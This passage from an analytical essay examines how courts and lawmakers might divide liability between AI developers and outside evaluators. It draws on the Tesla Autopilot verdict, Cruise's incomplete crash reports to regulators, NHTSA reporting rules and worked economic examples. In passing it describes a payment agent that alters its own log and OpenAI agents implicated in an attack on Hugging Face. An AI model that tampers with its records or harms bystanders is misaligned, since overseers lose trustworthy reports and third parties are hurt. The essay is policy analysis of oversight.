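Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides this into $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Tesla does not have to pay the share of about $86.4 million assigned to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

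The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which make up most of the roughly $243 million the company owes. Punitive damages punish a defendant's own conduct, so McGee's share of the fault did not reduce them.

Tesla says that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek (2026). If the limit applies to Tesla's own share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total award to about $170 million. If it applies to the full $129 million, it would be $387 million, and the award would not change. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

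McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road while a machine drove for them. The results differed partly because a civil jury can divide fault between several parties, while a criminal court decides only whether the defendant is guilty. The Benavides jury could hold McGee mainly responsible and still find the company liable for a product that, in the plaintiffs' view, had encouraged him to trust it too much.

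In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the verdict could discourage innovation (Kang 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict, again blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

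### The missing crash data

The plaintiffs nearly had to argue their case without some of the best evidence. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent video and sensor data to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Police and the plaintiffs sought the data, but Tesla said for years that it didn't have it. Tesla eventually found its copy after a specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer that showed the upload.

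The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not meant to conceal anything. Even if that is true, only Tesla could search its servers, so it was responsible for searching them properly before answering. Anthropic had the same responsibility when METR asked about its training records, but it corrected its answer before METR published its review.

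Missing data can also affect how a jury divides fault. The evidence against a driver like McGee is easy to find, because he can admit that he dropped his phone and the police can measure where the car went. The evidence against the manufacturer is largely in the car's records of what its cameras and software detected. If those records disappear, jurors will hear much more about the driver's mistakes than the car's, and may give the driver more blame than he deserves.

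### What Cruise showed regulators

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph while she was trapped underneath.

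The next day, Cruise staff discussed the crash with several authorities, including California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. The dragging was the most important fact about the Cruise car's behaviour, since another driver had caused the first collision.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | What happened to the information about the dragging |
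|---|---|---|
| Reporters | Statements that the car had braked aggressively | Cruise did not add it after staff learned of it |
| DMV, October 3 | A video on a conference call | The DMV said the video ended when the car first stopped; Cruise said it had shared the full video |
| NHTSA, October 3 | A video on a conference call | Connection problems interfered with the video, and staff did not mention the dragging |
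| NHTSA, first written reports | A description of the crash | Cruise left it out |

The DMV said it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and that it received the rest of the video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video from the beginning.

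Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. In January 2024, the firm reported that Cruise had tried to play the full video in its meetings with regulators, but that internet problems had probably prevented officials from seeing all of it or made it hard for them to do so. Cruise's staff had intended the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators.

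This makes the defence more believable but not a much better excuse. Trying to play a video over a bad connection doesn't necessarily tell the audience what is in it. Anyone from Cruise on the calls could have said that the car moved again after stopping and dragged the woman. Officials could have asked whether it had, but they had little reason to suspect it if the video appeared to end with a stationary car. The bad connection also can't explain why Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports.

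Cruise paid three fairly small penalties. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, approved a $112,500 penalty in June 2024. In September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to give the agency more information about its cars and crashes. In November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case after three years if Cruise kept to the terms.

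Cruise's penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise much more. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service a year later. The DMV could do that damage quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate, whereas AI developers usually don't need a regulator's permission to keep using a model.

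### The federal crash-reporting order

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020, but the assessments were still voluntary in June 2021, when it issued its Standing General Order. The order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems like Cruise's and driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a manufacturer isn't exempt from reporting if the system switched off just before the crash.

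Originally, companies had to report a serious crash within one day of learning about it and send an update after ten days. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 replaced these deadlines with a single limit of five days. Under the amendment, companies also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only reason to report it was that a vehicle had to be towed away. They still report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, but the amendment excluded those that caused less than about $1,000 of damage.

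The longer deadline gives companies time to check their facts, though regulators may hear about a dangerous fault four days later than before. The extra time would have made little difference in Cruise's case, because many employees already knew about the dragging when the company filed its first report.

Poor crash data is a harder problem because the order doesn't require companies to equip their cars to record and transmit every crash, so a company that collects less data will probably have fewer crashes to report. The reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, whether from the car itself, a customer, the police, a lawsuit or the news. A company therefore can't ignore a newspaper report just because its car sent no data.

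Suppose two manufacturers each have 1,000 reportable crashes, but one learns of 900 and the other of 300. If both report every crash they know about, both have obeyed the order, but the second manufacturer's cars appear three times as safe. NHTSA warns that companies differ in their ability to record and transmit crash data, and that its figures are not adjusted for how far each company's cars have driven.

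In its investigation of Autopilot, NHTSA found in 2024 that Tesla mostly received data from crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar safety devices. Only about 18% of crashes reported to American police set off an airbag, so this data can leave out a large share of crashes. Some of those are very serious. In Tempe, the Volvo's airbags did not deploy when it hit and killed Herzberg.

In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA can fine a company that receives notice of a crash and reports it late, but a company can't report a crash it never learns about. NHTSA could at least require manufacturers to state what share of their cars can transmit crash data and which kinds of crash trigger a transmission. It could then publish this information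 beside the crash counts.

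## Rules for dividing responsibility when one side holds the information

The way courts divide a loss affects what both sides do long before anything goes wrong. If a developer pays only for faults it knew about, it has a reason to know less. If an overseer never pays, it risks only its reputation when it ignores a warning. Lawmakers could choose among four rules for dividing a loss between an AI developer and an outside overseer:

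- Developer pays: the developer bears the whole loss, whatever the overseer did.
- Shared fault: a court gives each side a percentage, as the Benavides jury did, and each pays only its own part.
- Full liability: either side can owe the whole loss, as under joint and several liability.
- Red-flag rule: the developer bears the loss unless the overseer ignored a red flag or hid the limits of its review, in which case the overseer pays part of it.

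### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists who study law often begin by asking who could have prevented a harm at the lowest cost. They call that party the "cheapest cost avoider", and Manta traces the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi in *Best Cost Avoider*. Under a related test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

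The Hand test requires a court to compare, after the accident, the cost of precautions with the expected harm they would have prevented. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, would have the court decide only which party was in the best position to compare these costs and act on the comparison. That party would pay even if nobody proved it careless (strict liability). This rule suits disputes with AI developers because a court would need the developer's records to make the comparison itself, but can fairly easily establish that the developer had them.

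### A worked example

Suppose a failure would cause $100 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $10 million. If the developer discloses what it knows, the overseer and the deployer can take precautions, and the chance falls to 4%. Disclosure costs the developer $2 million. A routine inquiry, made without any sign of trouble, costs the overseer $5 million. It cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 7% if the developer hasn't disclosed what it knows, and from 4% to 3% if it has.

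| Precaution | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Disclosure | 4% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Routine inquiry | 7% | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Both | 3% | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Disclosure alone has the lowest total cost. Routine inquiry costs 5 and prevents at most 3 in expected harm, so requiring it would waste money. Under the Hand test, a developer is negligent if it stays silent, but an overseer is not negligent for skipping routine inquiry.

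Now suppose the overseer sees a red flag, such as unexplained gaps in the payment agent's log, and the chance of harm is 40%. The gaps show where to look, so an inquiry costing 5 would cut the chance to 10% and prevent expected harm of 30. An inquiry that removed only three tenths of the risk, like the routine one, would still prevent expected harm of 12. Both amounts exceed the cost of the inquiry, so the overseer should follow up in either case.

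### How the four rules perform

If the developer pays for everything, it has a strong reason to disclose, since spending 2 saves it 6. But the overseer faces no liability for ignoring the red flag. If it ignores the flag, the expected harm is 40, compared with a total of 15 for the inquiry and the remaining risk. Overseers do have other reasons to be careful, and METR pressed Anthropic about its training records without any threat of damages. A less conscientious overseer may need that threat.

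Suppose that under shared fault the developer expects to pay a fixed share *s* of any loss. Disclosure then saves it 6*s*, so it discloses only if 6*s* exceeds 2, which means *s* must be more than one third. By coincidence, Tesla's 33% share in the Benavides case would fall just short, because 6 × 0.33 is 1.98.

The developer's share must be even higher to encourage disclosure if the overseer makes routine inquiries. Disclosure then cuts the chance of harm from 7% to 3% and saves the developer only 4*s*, so the developer discloses only if it expects to pay more than half the loss. A law that makes overseers check more can therefore give developers less reason to disclose, unless it also makes developers pay more of the loss.

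A sensible jury would vary the developer's share, perhaps assigning it 60% if it hid the fault and 20% if it disclosed it. The developer would then lose an expected 6 by staying silent and 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 by disclosing, so it would disclose. But the jury has to know whether the developer hid the fault, and much of the evidence is in the developer's own files.

Full liability helps injured people most when one side can't pay. Wirecard's shareholders, for instance, could have claimed their whole loss from EY. But full liability would not make the overseer in the example more careful in routine cases. After the developer discloses, an overseer that expects to pay the full 100 still won't spend 5 on an inquiry that saves 1. It will add the expected loss of 4 to its fee.

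The higher fee can also drive away careful developers. Suppose half of developers are careful, with an expected loss of 4, and half are careless, with an expected loss of 10. An overseer that can't tell them apart has to add about 7 to every fee. Careful developers would then pay 7 for protection worth 4 to them, and might give up voluntary reviews. If they did, only careless developers would remain, and the overseer would have to add 10.

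The red-flag rule avoids most of these problems. An overseer that follows up a red flag pays none of the loss, while one that ignores it has a 40% chance of paying its part. The inquiry costs 5, so the overseer will follow up if its part is more than 12.5, because 40% of 12.5 is 5. The developer should still pay more than a third of the loss, because otherwise it could gain by staying silent and hoping the overseer is careless. In this example, a court could make the careless overseer pay between about 13 and 66 and preserve both incentives.

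The rule also gives overseers a reason to state the limits of their review, which takes almost no effort. If an evaluator discloses that it never saw the developer's internal tests, a bank can keep a person approving payments. An evaluator that omits this and writes only that it found no evidence of log tampering should pay part of any loss the bank suffers by relying on that statement.

The red-flag rule's weakness is that courts have to decide, often with hindsight, what counts as a red flag. The Schmitt ruling set a similar test for device certifiers, and judges still disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland should have noticed PIP's fraud. Overseers can also avoid seeing red flags by looking at very little, so lawmakers would need to combine the rule with compulsory checks, as the EU did for device certifiers.

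### Why a careful developer should still pay

The red-flag rule makes a developer pay even if it disclosed everything and was unlucky, which may seem harsh. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) gives a good reason for this. Drivers who are liable only when careless will take care but drive too much, because pedestrians bear the cost of the accidents that careful driving doesn't prevent. Drivers who pay for every accident also consider that cost when deciding whether to make a trip.

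Suppose deploying the payment agent is worth 5 to the developer. Even with disclosure, the precaution and the remaining harm cost 6 in total, so the developer should not deploy it. If the developer is liable only for carelessness, it will spend 2 on disclosure, gain 3 and leave others with an expected loss of 4. If it is liable for all harm, it will not deploy the agent.

Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss. The choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. His model has no overseer, but the reasoning applies fairly well to developers and overseers. The public wants fewer dangerous deployments and probably more outside reviews, so the developer should bear any loss that occurs even when everyone has been careful.

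Customers may need less protection than bystanders. In Shavell's model, customers who know how risky each seller is will avoid the dangerous ones, which gives sellers a reason to be careful even without liability. That reason disappears if customers know only the average risk. A restaurant can't charge more for better hygiene, for example, if diners can't tell it from its rivals. Buyers of AI systems are often in the same position as those diners. Bystanders such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, can't protect themselves by choosing another supplier. Spier and Van Loo (2025) similarly distinguish an online platform's incentives to protect its participants from its incentives to protect bystanders.

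### If the assumptions fail

The example assumes that a court will always trace the harm to the developer. If the court does so only half the time when the developer stays silent, but always when the developer has disclosed the fault, the developer is better off hiding it. Even under the developer-pays rule, silence costs the developer an expected 5, while disclosure costs 2 + 4 = 6. Liability for the loss alone is therefore not enough when the developer also controls the evidence. To make disclosure the better choice here, the law would have to add a penalty of more than 20 in the cases where someone proves concealment.

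Developers may also be unable to pay for the harm. A developer with assets of 30 can lose at most 30, so cutting the chance of harm by six percentage points saves it 1.8, which is less than the cost of disclosure. A catastrophe could cost more than even the leading developers have. Lawmakers would then need to require precautions in advance, since no way of dividing the damages afterwards would give developers enough reason to take them.

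Disclosure also has to reach people who will act on it. Boeing told some FAA staff about the stronger MCAS, but not the ones deciding what pilots needed to learn. If there is a one in four chance that anyone acts on the information, disclosure prevents expected harm of 1.5, which doesn't justify its burden of 2. A developer that sends a warning to a general mailbox has done much less than one that tells the engineer who can change the permissions.

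If software cut the cost of an inquiry from 5 to below 1, a routine inquiry would be worthwhile even after full disclosure. EY's letter to OCBC would have been that kind of check, cheap enough that an auditor should send it without waiting for a red flag.

Like Shavell's analysis, the example treats both sides as risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average cost, and ignores the cost of going to court. But a small nonprofit might reasonably care much more about avoiding one ruinous judgment than about the average cost, and PIP's patients waited years for their money. Both points favour clear rules that lead to fewer lawsuits, even if a more flexible rule would be fairer in some cases.

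### When an overseer is a gatekeeper

Lawyers have a separate theory, gatekeeper liability, for private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by withholding their cooperation (Kraakman 1986, *Gatekeepers*). EY fits this description well, since Wirecard collapsed soon after EY refused to sign its accounts.

Most AI evaluators can't block a release. METR should answer for what it wrote and for limits it failed to mention, but it would be unfair to hold it responsible for a release it couldn't block. If a law required an evaluator's approval before release, it would be fair for evaluators to bear a larger share of the loss.

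Even for real gatekeepers, *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that the law should add gatekeeper liability only if, together with the liability of the company and the individuals involved, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives. The paper considers this very hard to establish. In the example, liability for ignoring a red flag easily meets the standard because an inquiry costing 5 prevents 30, but liability for failing to make a routine inquiry does not.

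### Rules that make the informed side speak

Ayres and Gertner (1989), in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, study the rules courts apply when a contract doesn't cover something. They argue that courts should sometimes choose a rule the better-informed party would dislike, so that that party reveals what it knows in order to avoid the rule. They call this a penalty default.

Their best-known illustration is *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken shaft to be replaced, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay the lost profits because the carrier had not known that the delay would stop the mill. Under this rule, a miller who wants compensation for lost profits has to tell the carrier in advance how much depends on the shaft, so the carrier can take more care or charge more.

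A penalty default for AI could make the developer pay the bank for any failure caused by a fault that the developer knew about and didn't describe. If the developer had warned the bank that the agent sometimes alters its log, and the bank still let the agent make payments unsupervised, the bank would bear part of the loss. Developers might respond by listing every fault they could imagine, so only a warning specific enough to act on should count. The bank's customers never agreed to this arrangement, and their right to compensation should not depend on what the developer told the bank.

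The same approach would work for overseers. A court could treat an evaluator as having seen any record it didn't list as missing, which would extend the effect of California's AB 1405 beyond registered auditors.

### What silence shows

Economists have a strong argument for counting silence against a developer that could disclose. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) attribute it to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and the other by Milgrom. Suppose five developers have measured their models' chance of failure at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and each can prove its figure. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average, 6%, so the developer at 2% gains by publishing. Customers then assume an average of 7% for the others, so the developer at 4% also publishes. The same reasoning leads the developers at 6% and 8% to publish. Only the developer at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing,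 so customers can correctly infer the worst from its silence.

The Duke slides give two conditions for this result. First, the company always has the information, and the public knows that it does. Second, disclosure costs nothing. AI developers often meet neither condition. If publishing a figure gave away trade secrets worth as much to the developer as 2.5 percentage points of risk, the developers at 2% and 4% would still publish, but the one at 6% would not. Customers would then know only that a silent developer was at 6%, 8% or 10%.

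A developer may also have no result to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell a bad result from an inconclusive one. Suppose 20% of models have a serious fault, and customers think there is a 60% chance that a developer has a clear test result. Every developer with a good result publishes it. The chance that a silent developer's model is faulty is then

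0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.38

or about 38%. It would be 100% if customers knew that every developer had a clear result. An overseer can strengthen the inference by first asking for a list of the tests the developer ran.

Even the best performers may choose not to disclose their results. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings, while somewhat lower-rated ones did so to stand out. A developer with an excellent reputation might similarly see little to gain from publishing another good result.

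An overseer should count silence against a developer only after asking for a specific record that the developer has or should have kept. If the developer is withholding the record to protect secrets, it should also have a chance to show it to someone both sides trust. If it still refuses, a court could presume that the record would have shown the fault, and let the developer rebut this by producing it. This partly answers Buck's worry about rating developers on their silence, because the overseer draws a conclusion about one missing record and does not have to guess how bad the developer is overall. This approach would also reduce the advantage a developer gains by controlling the evidence.

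### Many hands inside the developer

These rules treat a developer as one person, but many people inside a company hold the knowledge and make the decisions. Thompson (1980) called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Braham and van Hees distinguish two versions of the problem. In a responsibility void, several people together produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmented responsibility, different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. OpenAI's handling of its agents before the Hugging Face attack looks more like fragmented responsibility. The staff who advised against stopping the June run, the leaders who restarted the tests and whoever was in charge of the escalation rules can each explain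 a different part of it.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who didn't foresee the exact mistake are still responsible if mistakes of that kind were probable, as safety shortcuts are when staff have strong incentives to finish quickly. By this standard, OpenAI's leaders can't fully excuse the July restart by pointing out that nobody had told them about the message board. They should also explain why the company had no reliable way of telling them.

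For damages, a court should treat the developer as knowing whatever its staff learned in their work. Otherwise, a company could reduce its liability by keeping its teams from talking to each other. For answerability, Thompson recommends making specific people responsible for monitoring how the organisation works and for changing it or recommending changes. He acknowledges the irony of adding more hands to solve a problem of many hands, but the new ones would have precisely defined duties. A developer could make one manager responsible for collecting alerts about agents and signing every disclosure to overseers, so that everyone would know whom to ask first if a warning failed to reach an evaluator.

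Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but notes that these can conflict because people often learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same. For example, an evaluator that signs a weak review might argue that the developer would otherwise have hired a more lenient one. If that excused one evaluator, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for the review.

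### Small evaluators and large damages

One objection to making overseers pay damages is that most AI evaluators are small. An evaluator held liable for $100 million may go bankrupt, and the victims will still not get their money. Others may stop evaluating to avoid that risk.

This is a strong objection to full liability. Even a perfectly careful evaluator would face an expected loss of 4 on every review after disclosure, and METR charges no fee that it could raise to cover the loss. Under the red-flag rule, a careful evaluator would expect to pay almost nothing in damages. If, in 5% of failures, courts wrongly found that it had ignored a red flag and made it pay 20, the expected cost per review would be 0.04 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.04. Its legal bills might well be higher, so a court should be able to dismiss weak claims early.

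Liability for carelessness can also give an evaluator a reason to follow up even if it couldn't pay for the whole loss. In the example, it needs to be able to pay only a little more than 12.5%. Lawmakers could cap an evaluator's liability somewhat above that level and require it to hold enough assets or insurance to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets, even when their work is worthwhile. He also finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the insured party is, and to weaken it otherwise. An insurer could observe an evaluator's care more easily if the evaluator published what it requested and what it received.

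Few evaluators could pay or insure even a small percentage of a very large harm. If a failure caused $1 billion of damage, 12.5% would be $125 million. For such harms, deterrence would have to rely more on the threat of losing a licence or a place on a public register. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira propose a useful minimum rule that companies get credit for using outside experts only if those experts face a meaningful threat of liability or at least transparency. Under this rule, a developer whose evaluator can't afford damages could still cite the review in court, but only if it disclosed the evaluator's work and the limits on it.

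### Reporting duties and the incentive not to look

The other objection is that developers may decide to look for fewer faults if they have to report every one they find. The crash-reporting order for cars has a similar weakness.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a lower penalty for those who report themselves can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose a regulator discovers one in four unreported incidents and fines the developer 80 for each. A developer that hides an incident faces an expected fine of 20. If the fine for a reported incident is 19, the developer is better off reporting it, but still pays nearly as much as it would on average by hiding it. The regulator also spends less on investigations.

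Their argument is about people who already know what they have done, but a developer can avoid finding out. If the law fines only developers that knew about an incident, one that never searches its records pays nothing, while one that searches and reports pays 19. The fine for unreported incidents should therefore also cover those that a reasonable search would have found. A developer that doesn't search then still faces the expected fine of 20. It also has a reason to search because it can then fix a fault before the fault causes harm that the developer would have to pay for. These incentives work only if developers have a duty to keep basic records.

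Near misses need more generous treatment. If outsiders would discover only one in a hundred, the expected fine for hiding one is 0.8, so even a modest fine for reporting would lead the developer to hide it. A state should charge nothing for a near miss that a developer reports promptly, but should still be able to order changes if the report reveals a danger. The discount should apply only to fines, because an injured person's loss is the same whether or not the developer reported it.
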